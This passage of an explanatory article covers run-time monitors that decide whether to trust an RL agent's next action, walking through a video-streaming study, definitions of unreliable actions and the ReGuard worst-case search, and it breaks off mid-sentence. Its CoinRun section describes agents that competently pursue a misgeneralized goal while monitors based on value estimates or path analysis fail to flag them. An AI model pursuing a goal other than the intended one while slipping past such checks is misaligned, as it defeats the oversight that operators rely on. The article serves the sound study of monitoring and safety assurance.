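# Detecting at run time when a trained agent's next action cannot be trusted

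## Deciding whether to trust an agent's next action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and over many attempts changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers often train it in a simulator or on recorded data before putting it to work, where it sooner or later meets a situation that its training did not contain. The agent will still act, because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess.

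Online safety assurance is the attempt to supply the missing warning that an agent's next action cannot be trusted. A second piece of software, the reliability rule, runs beside the agent and decides before each action whether to rely on the agent. If not, a simpler or safer procedure (the fallback policy) can take over, or the system can stop and call a person.

### The agent and its vocabulary

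A Markov decision process can describe a small robot that carries parcels along the pavement to people's doors. At each time step t, the world is in a state s_t, which includes the robot's position, the people nearby, the battery charge and how slippery the ground is. The robot takes an action a_t, such as rolling forward or turning left, and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s_t and a_t.

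The robot receives observations from its camera and wheel sensors but has no access to the state itself. Its observations do not include slipperiness, for example. It can use the observation history h_t, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the current run. Its policy, π, is the procedure that turns h_t into an action or probabilities over actions.

Suppose the developers set a reward of −1 for every step on the road and +20 for the step on which the parcel arrives. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, say 0.9. A robot three steps from the door then collects −1, −1 and +20, and its return, the discounted sum, is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. A robot that gets permanently stuck behind a bin collects −1 at every step, so its return is −10. The value function gives the average return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on.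 If the robot delivers from this corner nine times in ten and gets stuck the tenth time, the corner has a value of 0.9 × 14.3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 11.87.

If the pavement has clear ice that the camera does not detect, and the robot gets stuck half the time, the true value of the corner falls to 2.15. A value function learned from summer runs still returns 11.87 because its input has not changed, and the policy still outputs the same move.

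### Why deployment differs from training

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) use μ_train for the probability distribution of the histories that an agent meets in training, and μ_test for the distribution of those it meets in deployment (its use after training). They point out that the established guarantees about how a learned model performs on new data hold only when the two distributions are the same.

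They often differ because the agent learned in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that no simulator is perfect, and many of the causes it lists apply to the delivery robot. Friction and debris vary along a real surface in ways that simulators ignore or replace with simple random noise. Parts wear, and a sagging battery voltage lowers the torque that the motors can deliver. Real pedestrians don't follow the predefined patterns that simulated ones do. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, which then partly account for its good score in simulation.

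Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in the real world. The performance gap can be small even though the reality gap never closes entirely. For example, policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. So an out-of-distribution history, one that is unlikely under μ_train, does not by itself show that the next action will be bad.

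Training on real data removes the need for a simulator, but the data are still finite. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which the makers claim safety. A rare European sign is within them, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set covers well enough. A rule that only flags unfamiliar inputs will miss this last case, because the sign resembles the training data.

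The world also changes after training ends. Hodge and colleagues mention heavier fog than planned for, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) expect such mismatches to be normal for real systems, because training cannot recreate every possible situation.

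The agent can also cause the mismatch itself. Müller and colleagues describe an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, which now faces a stranger scene than the one it started with. Even without an outside change, a small steering error can bring the delivery robot closer to the kerb than it came in any training run. The policy has little experience there, so its next error may well be larger.

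### The formal problem

Rotman and colleagues named the task the online safety assurance problem. Given access to the agent's training data, one has to devise a rule that decides, from the history h_t observed in deployment, whether the agent's next decision π(h_t) is reliable. As a function:

f(training information, h_t) → {reliable, unreliable}

*Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020) appeared that November at HotNets, a computer networking workshop, with a video-streaming agent as its test case. In their slides, Rotman and colleagues ask what happens when a policy learned for one Markov decision process has to work in another, and they claim to be the first to tackle the issue. The claim fits their formulation better than the general idea, because Sedlmeier and colleagues had already worked on uncertainty-based out-of-distribution classification for reinforcement-learning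 agents. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites that earlier work.

At each step, the robot observes, the policy proposes an action, the rule determines whether to trust it, and then the wheels turn. The rule can therefore check whether earlier actions had the effects they should have had, but it cannot see the effect of the action it is judging. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) start from this limit in *ReAP*, a monitoring system for robot arms. They argue that from the same state, one action may lead to recovery and another to further trouble, and that the scene may look normal until the bad action has begun. Their monitor scores the current camera image for signs of failure. It also uses that image and the proposed actions to predict a compact description of the upcoming image, and scores that prediction too.

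Liu and colleagues use a score that rises with early detection of failed runs and falls with false alarms on successful ones. On a set of simulated tasks, adding the look-ahead prediction raised the score from 0.671 to 0.701 for one general-purpose robot policy and from 0.750 to 0.780 for another. Both gains are modest, and the first is not much larger than the spread of about 0.02 between repetitions.

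Agia's (2026) Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, defines a closely related problem. His detector also takes the history up to step t, and it returns "ok" or "failure", where "failure" means that the policy will not complete its task if it continues for the rest of the run. The two functions can disagree, because the delivery robot may take one bad step and recover, or take a hundred sensible-looking steps and never reach the door. Agia's detector also requires less from training, since a small set of successful runs, recorded after the policy has passed its checks, is enough to set its threshold.

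### Why a check on single inputs falls short

Machine learning has long had methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, many of them developed for image classifiers. Such a detector decides whether a picture resembles the training pictures, and its decision does not affect which picture comes next. Müller and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is different, because images, audio and text are static data and involve no sequence of decisions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for such detectors, write that a classifier is given its test image, whereas a policy helps to generate its own future inputs.

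On the icy pavement, no single camera frame looks wrong. A rule can detect the problem only if it keeps the command to roll forward one metre and the frames from before and after it, which together show only thirty centimetres of progress. Agia makes the related point that checks on individual inputs and outputs do not fully capture failures that build up from several errors correlated in time. A robot whose policy keeps issuing the same command may stall, and every picture it takes while stalled can look ordinary.

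The agent's influence on its inputs even affects how one can build a test. Mittag and colleagues create some sensor problems by altering recordings of normal runs. For faults in the actions or in the physics they have to run the agent live, since the states it visits depend on how the policy responds to the fault. (The altered recordings have a limitation of their own, which is that the policy never gets to react to the false readings.)

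Müller and colleagues complain that much of the research avoids these difficulties. They cite experiments in which the anomaly is random noise or an upside-down observation, and the detector looks at one observation at a time. An ordinary image-recognition method could probably handle those cases. They want experiments with anomalies that belong to the environment, such as road workers who occasionally appear, and with conditions that drift over time.

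In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared a detector that receives states and actions with one that receives only states, in six simulated environments. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance. Including the actions raised AUROC by 0.010 and triggered the alarm six steps sooner. Averaging the score over the last twenty steps, instead of using only the latest step, added 0.040 for faults of moderate severity. On these tasks, averaging over time improved AUROC more than including the actions did. However, the full detector reached 0.958, which left little room for any one component to show a large effect, and the faults were artificial. The result weakens the claim that a detector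 must see the actions, but not the argument that the steps in a history depend on one another and that the agent helps to produce them.

### Testing, retraining and robustness

A reliability rule evaluates one action under the conditions at that moment, which testers may not have included when they evaluated the whole agent before release. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues explain in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that safety guarantees from the design stage depend on assumptions about how learned components behave in new environments, and that a monitor can estimate at run time how confident one should be that those assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues likewise add a run-time monitor after data collection, training and independent verification.

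The reliability rule decides whether to use the policy's output and, unlike retraining, does not change the policy. Agia notes that methods that retrain a robot on human corrections apply after failures have occurred, so something still has to catch a failure while it is happening. He also doubts that more training data will remove this need, because an open-ended environment will eventually produce a situation that leads to an error, however large the dataset. His argument rests on the variety of the world, not on a measured result, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who expects a dataset to cover every situation.

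Making an agent more robust may make it harder to detect novel situations. Developers do this partly by teaching agents to ignore whatever does not matter for the task, for instance by training on many random variations of the scenery, but a detector may need that information. Müller and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one place to another on the highway. It may learn to disregard the landscape, including the first signs of a forest fire, which a detector could have reported to the operator. Müller and colleagues would like agents that both cope with novelty and report it, but they leave open whether training for one makes the other worse. They also concede that small changes a detector can safely ignore are hard to distinguish from changes it should flag.

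### The steps of the task

For the delivery robot, the work would go in this order:

1. Define "unreliable". The developers have to decide whether the word covers any unfamiliar pavement, an action worse than the fallback's, or a parcel that will never arrive.
2. Keep the right information from training, which may be the raw recordings, a model fitted to them, or a set of successful runs.
3. Compute a reliability signal, a number at each step that rises as trust falls.
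4. Turn the signal into an alarm. This means choosing a threshold and deciding how long the signal must stay above it, and the choice trades needless stops on ordinary days against late warnings on icy ones.
5. Test the rule on runs with known problems and on runs without any, and check that the robot with its rule and fallback does better than the robot alone.

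## A complete example from video streaming

Rotman and colleagues tested their idea on video streaming. The stakes are low, since a bad decision only reduces picture quality or freezes the video for a few seconds. But the problem has the same parts as the delivery robot's: an agent that learned in simulation, networks that differ from the simulated ones, and a simple procedure that can take over. The study was a first attempt, and its methods were not new even in 2020, but it is a good place to start because it covers every step of the task in eight pages.

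### The agent and its fallback

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate means more data per second of video, so the chunk looks better but takes longer to download. The player downloads chunks into a buffer ahead of playback. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives. Before each download, a program has to choose a bitrate without knowing how fast the network will be.

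The learned policy in the study is Pensieve, a neural network introduced in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017). Its inputs are the network speed (throughput) and download time of the last eight chunks, the next chunk's size at each bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the value function. Pensieve doesn't need the critic after training, but one of the three reliability signals below needs value estimates at run time.

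The fallback policy chooses a bitrate based only on how much video is in the buffer. The simplest version in *Using the Buffer to Avoid Rebuffers* (2014) requests the lowest bitrate until the buffer holds 90 seconds of video, then raises the bitrate linearly as the buffer fills. Rotman and colleagues used a version by Mao and colleagues with much lower thresholds. It tries to keep at least five seconds of video in the buffer and requests the highest bitrate when the buffer holds more than fifteen.

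Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve matched or beat the best existing methods, with average gains of 12% to 25%, and that it worked well on networks it had not been trained on. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reported less favorable results in *Learning in situ*. They ran a public website that streamed live television and randomly assigned each session to one of several methods. The picture was frozen for 0.17% of viewing time with Pensieve and 0.19% with buffer-based control, but Pensieve's picture quality was slightly lower. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of viewing per method would not be enough to establish a 20% difference in stalling, so Pensieve's small lead there may be due to chance. The comparison of picture quality is also slightly unfair to Pensieve, because it was designed to achieve a high bitrate rather than a high score on the trial's quality measure.

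Yan and colleagues' own method puts a learned predictor of download times inside a hand-written controller and trains the predictor on data from the website itself. It had less stalling than buffer-based control and slightly better pictures, so the trial does not show that learning is a mistake in this field. The trial also justified both of Rotman and colleagues' choices, because Pensieve was strong in familiar conditions and weak elsewhere, while buffer-based control worked tolerably almost everywhere.

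### Scoring a viewing session

The study measures success by quality of experience, or QoE. For a video of N chunks:

QoE = Σ R_n − μ Σ T_n − Σ |R_{n+1} − R_n|

R_n is the bitrate of chunk n, and T_n is the number of seconds the picture froze because of that chunk's download. The last term penalises changes in quality between neighbouring chunks, which viewers find annoying. Mao and colleagues express bitrates in megabits per second and set the weight μ to 4.3, so one second of frozen picture subtracts as much as a chunk at the highest bitrate adds.

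Suppose a player downloads four chunks at 1.2, 2.85, 2.85 and 1.2 megabits per second, and the picture freezes for half a second. The bitrates add up to 8.1. Subtracting 2.15 for the freeze and 1.65 for each of the two changes in quality leaves a score of 2.65. A player that had stayed at 1.2 throughout without freezing would have scored 4.8. Under this formula, an agent that overestimates the network soon scores lower than one that stays at a low bitrate.

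### Six datasets and thirty-six pairs

Two of the six datasets are recordings of real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. Rotman and colleagues generated the other four by drawing every throughput value independently from a fixed probability distribution:

- a gamma distribution with shape 1 and scale 2
- a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 2
- a logistic distribution with mean 4 and scale 0.5
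- an exponential distribution with scale 1

Each value in the synthetic networks is drawn independently, whereas slow moments on a real phone network tend to cluster together. The first and last datasets also differ only in scale, because a gamma distribution with shape 1 is an exponential distribution.

Rotman and colleagues used 70% of each real dataset for training and kept 30% for testing. They trained on each of the six datasets and tested on all six, which gives 36 pairs. The training and test data come from the same distribution in 6 pairs and are mismatched in the other 30. Only two of the mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and Belgium to Norway, use real data for both training and testing. The other 28 use synthetic data for at least one of the two, so the averages over mismatched pairs mostly describe artificial changes.

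The test video has 48 chunks of about four seconds. Rotman and colleagues joined five copies end to end, so a session has 240 decisions and lasts roughly sixteen minutes.

### Three reliability signals

The first signal is novelty detection, which checks the agent's input. At each step the program computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten most recent throughput measurements. It passes the latest five of these pairs (10 numbers) to a one-class support vector machine if the agent trained on a real network, or the latest thirty (60 numbers) if it trained on a synthetic one. The support vector machine learns a small region containing most of the training examples, so it needs no examples of bad networks. It returns +1 for a new example inside the region and −1 for one outside.

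Because the windows overlap, five pairs cover the last 14 chunks, or about a minute of video. Thirty pairs cover 39 chunks, more than two and a half minutes. Rotman and colleagues chose the longer window because they found that the synthetic data required it, which they attributed to the high variance of those distributions. A detector that waits for its windows to fill therefore cannot classify anything on a synthetic network until about a sixth of the session is over.

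This detector does not read the buffer level or the agent's choices. If Pensieve's choices nearly empty the buffer on an ordinary network, the support vector machine will still return +1, even if Pensieve has rarely been in that situation before.

The agent ensemble looks at the output instead. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points, and here it consists of five Pensieve agents. Each one outputs its six probabilities, and the program averages them. It then measures how far each agent's probabilities p are from the average q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

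D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over the actions a

The signal is the sum of these divergences. In a simplified example with three agents and two bitrates, two agents give the higher bitrate a probability of 0.8 and the third gives it 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The divergences are about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.33, and the signal is about 0.52. If all three agents agreed, the signal would be 0.

The value ensemble consists of five value functions, again with different starting points, but all trained to predict the future reward of the same agent. The signal is the sum of the five predictions' distances from their average.

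The program throws away the two outputs furthest from the average before it computes either kind of disagreement. Suppose the five value functions return 42, 40, 41, 55 and 22. Their average is 40, and their distances from it are 2, 0, 1, 15 and 18, which add up to a disagreement of 36. After the program drops 55 and 22, the average of the remaining three is 41, the distances are 1, 1 and 0, and the disagreement is 2.

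Trimming presumably stops one or two badly trained networks from constantly raising alarms, but it can also hide real warnings. If the values are 42, 40, 41, 10 and 8, two of the five models predict serious trouble, and the program discards both, so the disagreement is again 2.

| | Novelty detection | Agent ensemble | Value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Recent throughput with training throughput | Action probabilities of five agents | Predictions of five value functions |
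| Window | Latest 5 or 30 pairs | Disagreement over 5 steps | Disagreement over 5 steps |
| Steps in a row before switching | 3 | Set by calibration | Set by calibration |
| Training time | Under 8 seconds | About 8 hours per agent | About 4 hours per value function |
| Time per decision | 0.5 ms | 3 ms | 4 ms |

Training five agents one after another would take about 40 hours on the study's hardware, and training five value functions would take about 20. The computation at run time hardly matters, because the player makes a decision only every few seconds.

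### From signal to alarm

With novelty detection, the system switches to buffer-based control after the support vector machine marks three readings in a row as strange by returning −1.

For both ensembles, the program computes the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, and switches when that variance, rather than the disagreement itself, has exceeded a threshold α for l steps in a row.

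This has an odd consequence, which follows from the published rule and is not something that Rotman and colleagues measured. Suppose the trimmed disagreement is 30 at every step. That may be far higher than anything in training, but a constant has a variance of 0, so the alarm never sounds. Now suppose that the disagreement is 2 for a while, jumps to 30 and stays there. The five-step windows after the jump are:

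| Window | Variance |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 30 | 125.44 |
| 2, 2, 2, 30, 30 | 188.16 |
| 2, 2, 30, 30, 30 | 188.16 |
| 2, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 125.44 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |

The jump appears in only four consecutive windows, so the system misses it if l is 5 or more. If l is 3, the system catches it as long as α is below 125.44.

In the mismatched tests the network is unfamiliar throughout, so there may be no jump to detect. Where the ensembles did raise an alarm, their disagreement must have fluctuated. Disagreement may well fluctuate more on unfamiliar networks, in which case its variance is a usable proxy for its level. But the rule would still miss disagreement that stays steady, however large it is.

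The values of α and l still have to be chosen. A rule that switches too readily will look very safe on strange networks but will switch away from the agent unnecessarily on familiar ones, so comparing signals at arbitrary thresholds would be meaningless. Rotman and colleagues first fixed the settings of novelty detection. For each training distribution, they then adjusted the thresholds of the two ensembles until all three systems achieved the same QoE on matched data. They compare this to the usual practice in novelty detection, where researchers fix the rate of correct detections of one kind, say at 95%, and report the rate for the other kind.

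The procedure is sensible, but it tests the signals at only one setting, which depends on how strict the support vector machine was. A stricter or looser setting might change the ranking. Rotman and colleagues left the effect of different thresholds to later research.

### What happened on the networks

When the training and test data matched, Pensieve beat buffer-based control on all six datasets. Adding any of the three safety rules produced a score between those of plain Pensieve and buffer-based control. The three rules performed equally well because the calibration ensured it. They scored below plain Pensieve because false alarms switched control to the weaker buffer-based policy on familiar networks.

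Pensieve usually did worse than buffer-based control when tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Rotman and colleagues give detailed scores for two agents, one trained on the Belgian data and one on the gamma distribution with shape 2, each tested on the five other datasets. Buffer-based control scored higher in all but one of these ten tests. In some of them, Pensieve did worse than a program that picks every bitrate at random.

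To compare results across datasets, the study uses a scale on which random choice scores 0 and buffer-based control scores 1. If random choice earned a QoE of −100 on some network and buffer-based control earned 300, a system that earned 200 would score 0.75. Over the 30 mismatched pairs, all three rules improved on plain Pensieve's minimum, mean and median. Among the three:

- Novelty detection had the best minimum and the best mean, which makes it the safest choice.
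- The value ensemble had the highest maximum. It can stay with Pensieve on a strange network if the value functions still agree, whereas novelty detection switches regardless.
- The agent ensemble did worst. Its minimum was far below the other two, and its mean was below that of random choice.

The agent ensemble nevertheless had a slightly better median than the others. Its mean was low because of disastrous results on a minority of pairs, and failing that way is about the worst a safety device can do.

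Beating plain Pensieve is also a weak test when the network is known to be unfamiliar. A player that never used Pensieve would score exactly 1 on every mismatched pair, by the definition of the scale. A safety rule is worth having only if familiar networks are common enough to make up for the mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Pensieve with its rule scores 0.2 above buffer-based control on familiar networks and 0.3 below it on the rest. Then it does better on average only if more than 60% of sessions are on familiar networks. The study doesn't estimate how often each case occurs in practice.

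### Does unfamiliar mean worse?

It is hard to square these results with the claim by Mao and colleagues that Pensieve generalises well. Part of the difference probably lies in the training data. Mao and colleagues trained on a mixture of broadband and mobile recordings. In one experiment they used only synthetic data, but with average speeds spread from 0.2 to 4.3 megabits per second, and that agent came within 1.6% to 10.8% of one trained on the real recordings. Rotman and colleagues gave each agent a single distribution. An agent that has only ever met one kind of network has little reason to do well on another. (Mao and colleagues' trials on live networks were also small, with ten viewings per method on each of three networks, and did not include buffer-based control.)

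A newer comparison falls in between. He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, trained Pensieve on five datasets and tested it on those and four others. On the five training datasets it averaged a QoE per chunk of 1.584, against 1.117 for buffer-based control. The four new networks gave a mixed picture:

| Network | Pensieve | Buffer-based control |
|---|---|---|
| 4G | 2.291 | 2.263 |
| 5G | 1.179 | 3.674 |
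| Wi-Fi | 1.767 | 1.333 |
| 3G in Norway | −0.465 | −0.418 |

The agent lost two thirds of the available score on 5G but was clearly the better choice on Wi-Fi. A rule that switched away from the agent whenever the network looked unfamiliar would have improved the result on 5G but worsened it on Wi-Fi. This is the practical argument for signals like the value ensemble, which are meant to detect whether the agent still performs well.

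Checking for unfamiliar statistics may not identify the networks on which a policy will perform badly. He and Liu (2026), in *NSMA*, tested Pensieve and another learned policy on a broadband dataset whose mean and variance both differ from those of the training data. Both policies kept their full lead over RobustMPC, a hand-written controller that plans several chunks ahead. The lead disappeared when He and Liu tested the policies on a reshuffled version of the training data, which had the same overall mean and variance but a different order.

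The broadband half of the result counts against a detector that uses means and deviations, since it could well raise an alarm on a network where the agent is doing fine. The reshuffling half is less damaging, because the support vector machine uses windows of ten measurements, not the statistics of a whole recording. For example, a network might deliver 1 megabit per second for ten chunks and then 5 for the next ten. The first window has mean 1 and deviation 0, and the last has mean 5 and deviation 0. Shuffling the twenty values would give most windows a mean near 3 and a deviation near 2. This change in input might be enough to trigger the detector, although nobody seems to have run that experiment with the 2020 settings. Missing the change might not do much harm either, as the learned policies in *NSMA* fell only to about the level of the hand-written controller.

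### Why the agents disagreed

Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the agent ensemble performed poorly because agents that start from different random values can each learn a different good policy. When the network speeds up, for example, one agent may move to a higher bitrate at once, while another waits for two more chunks to confirm the change. Both might collect nearly the same QoE over the session, even though their action probabilities differ widely when they choose.

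If so, the agents already disagree on the data they trained on. To keep the matched QoE at the agreed level, calibration has to set the threshold loose enough to allow this disagreement, and it will then miss many real problems.

Value functions should suffer less from this. In their slides, Rotman and colleagues reason that different good policies may choose different actions but would still have similar values. A simpler reason is that all five value functions in this study estimate the value of the same agent's policy, so they have one correct answer to converge on, whereas five separately trained agents do not.

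The explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. A direct test would check whether the agents' disagreement on matched and mismatched data overlaps more than the value functions' disagreement does. The variance rule may also contribute to the failure, since it misses cases where the agents disagree strongly but steadily. Rotman and colleagues conclude that agent ensembles are inherently less reliable for this purpose, but one experiment with one alarm rule cannot establish that. Repeating the experiment with the average disagreement in place of its variance would show how much of the failure comes from the signal rather than the alarm rule.

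### One application, one fallback, no labels

The study covers one application and one learned agent, and Rotman and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Streaming is also a forgiving case. Unlike a robot halfway through a turn, the player has seconds to decide, has only six actions to choose from, and can switch to the fallback at any chunk without danger.

The fallback matters as much as the signal, and the study tried only one fallback. Hand-written rules are not automatically safe. In He and Liu's *ReForge* comparison, the FDASH controller beat every other method on 5G but averaged −13.481 on Wi-Fi, where Pensieve scored 1.767. Even a perfect detector would have made results far worse if it had handed Wi-Fi sessions to FDASH. RobustMPC averaged 1.664 over the nine datasets, against 1.382 for buffer-based control, so Rotman and colleagues might have had better results under mismatch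 with a different fallback.

A system can also change individual actions instead of switching policies. In *SafeLink-Agent* (2026), a system for streaming over Starlink satellite links, the learned policy still proposes every bitrate, and an auditing program changes only the requests that break a safety rule. With Pensieve as the learned policy, this reduced the share of sessions with severe problems and improved QoE, because preventing long stalls outweighed the loss in bitrate. With another learned policy, the share of sessions with severe problems fell from 12.33% under a fixed rule to 11.01% under an auditor that also checked conditions such as a low buffer, but QoE fell from 4,311 to 4,271.

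Finally, Rotman and colleagues recorded the QoE of whole sessions but had no labels marking individual decisions, such as the bitrate for chunk 57, as reliable or unreliable. The results therefore cannot show how many alarms were justified, how late they came, or how many bad choices raised no alarm. A rule that switched at the right moment for the wrong reason would score no lower for it, and two rules could score equally while classifying nearly every decision differently.

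## Choosing what counts as an unreliable decision

Labeling the bitrate for chunk 57 as reliable or unreliable requires a definition of "unreliable". Rotman and colleagues didn't settle on one. Their novelty detector responded to unfamiliar networks, but they scored it on quality of experience, which doesn't always drop when the network is unfamiliar. At least five definitions are reasonable, and they can give the same action different labels.

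### Five definitions

Most of the definitions compare returns. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and the best possible policy acts from then on. V_π(s) is the value of leaving the agent in control, and V_fallback(s) is the value of switching to the fallback policy now. J(π; e) is the average return of policy π over a whole run in scenario e, where the scenario is everything the agent does not control, such as the network speeds during a video. π*_e is the best available policy for scenario e.

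| Definition | The action π(h_t) is unreliable if |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | μ_train(h_t) < ε |
| Action gap | max_a Q(s_t, a) − Q(s_t, π(h_t)) > δ |
| Regret | J(π*_e; e) − J(π; e) > τ |
| Handover | V_π(s_t) < V_fallback(s_t) − c |
| Failure | P(task fails within H steps, given s_t and π) > q |

The developers choose the thresholds ε, δ, τ and q and the horizon H, and c is whatever the switch itself costs.

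The delivery robot's icy corner shows how much the labels can differ. Rolling forward over the invisible ice works half the time and is worth 2.15. Suppose a detour over dry ground always works but takes six steps, making it worth 7.71. The fallback is to stop and wait for a person, who completes the delivery on the twentieth step, which gives a return of −5.95.

Rolling forward is reliable if judged by unfamiliarity, because the pictures look like those from summer. The action gap is 7.71 − 2.15 = 5.56, so the action is unreliable if the margin is set below 5.56. The chance of failure is one half, which most people would also call unreliable. But under the handover definition the robot should carry on, because rolling forward is worth 2.15 and handing over is worth −5.95. If the person needed only eight steps, handing over would be worth 4.35, and rolling forward would be labelled unreliable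 even though the robot and the ice were the same.

Regret applies to a whole run. If the reference is the best possible policy, regret is the discounted sum of the action gaps along the agent's own path. The gap at step t is, on average, V*(s_t) − r_t − γV*(s_{t+1}), where V*(s) is the largest Q(s, a). If we multiply each gap by γ^t and add them up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving V*(s_0) minus the agent's return, which is the regret. With γ = 0.9, an agent with an action gap of 0.5 at every step of a long run has a regret of about 5, even though every one of its actions would pass a margin of 1.

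The failure definition depends heavily on the horizon over which failures are counted. Agia's detector uses the rest of the run, so a sensible action can count as unreliable because of a mistake the policy will make two minutes later. A robot with a dying battery fails whatever it does, so all its actions count as unreliable even though no other action would have done better.

The handover definition most closely matches the choice the system faces, but it is hard to apply because it requires estimating the value of two policies in the situations where such estimates are least trustworthy. Measuring unfamiliarity requires only training data, which is probably why so much work starts with it.

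### Familiar and correct are different things

| | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar history | The robot rolls along dry pavement in summer | A car drives on past an ambulance that its software cannot tell from a large white car |
| Unfamiliar history | Pensieve beats buffer-based control on Wi-Fi networks absent from its training | Pensieve loses two thirds of the available score on 5G networks |

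(The two Pensieve examples are averages over sessions, so they only stand in for individual actions.)

A detector that flags unfamiliar histories gets two of the four cells wrong. Its needless alarm in the Wi-Fi case only reduces performance somewhat. The dangerous mistake is in the ambulance case, where it would raise no alarm.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known experiments on competent but wrong behaviour use CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

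A coin in the middle of a level is unlikely under the training distribution, so the history is not entirely familiar. But only one small object is out of place, and the agent's networks had apparently learned to ignore it. Langosco and colleagues used 950 images from different stages of the game to compare the critic's value estimates with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A reliability signal computed from such estimates cannot detect the misplaced coin. Five critics trained this way might well agree with one another, in which case a value ensemble would not flag the decision either.

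Looking for confused behaviour would also miss an agent that heads purposefully to the wrong place. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a given path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than an arbitrary policy. It was 0.9999 both for an agent that always found its goal and for one that headed to the wrong place. It was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost, so only that agent would look suspicious.

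In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved performance under every method they tested, but with the methods that relied on the agent's internal state, agents asked only after they had made a mistake. The researchers also found signs that the internal state does not represent the coin at all.

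Such agents also cause problems for the failure definition, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who labels runs by their outcome would mark more than half of the standard agent's runs as reliable, even if it collected those coins by accident.

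More varied training can remove the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents of Langosco and colleagues. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both fixes are easy to make, but the developers had to know to vary the coin's position.

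### Regret and the ReGuard system

In CoinRun's test levels, the coin is always reachable, so missing it is the agent's mistake. On a computer network, reward may be low even when the controller has made no mistake. If the connection delivers almost nothing for a minute, every controller scores badly. A rule that equates low reward with unreliability will then raise alarms even though switching to a fallback would not help.

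*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) therefore defines a failure as high regret. In one of its scenarios, a fast link occasionally drops packets. Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data, slows down so much that it delivers 94% less data than BBR, a hand-written controller. BBR ran on the same link, so Sage's shortfall was avoidable.

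Their system, ReGuard, searches for such scenarios before deployment. A search program trained by reinforcement learning builds a scenario one step at a time, for instance by setting the bandwidth for the next interval, within limits set by the operator, such as a maximum rate of packet loss. ReGuard then runs the agent and a set of reference policies through the same scenario. The search program's reward is the gap in performance between the best reference policy and the agent, so an outage in which all of them do equally badly earns no reward.

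Hè and colleagues applied this to three learned controllers:

- For Sage, the references are BBR and two older hand-written controllers, Cubic and NewReno.
- For Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers, they are simple rules such as choosing the server that will finish the job soonest.
- For Pensieve, the reference tries every sequence of bitrates over the next few chunks and keeps the one with the highest quality of experience.

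The Pensieve reference uses the network's future bandwidth, which no real player has access to, so part of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable.

ReGuard comes with a guarantee about how close the discovered scenario is to the worst one. Write R(e) for the true regret in scenario e and R̂(e) for the regret measured against the reference policies. Since the references can only be worse than the best available policy, R̂(e) ≤ R(e). Suppose the search ends within x of the largest possible R̂, and the references fall at most y short of the best policy in the true worst scenario e*. For the scenario ẽ that the search found:

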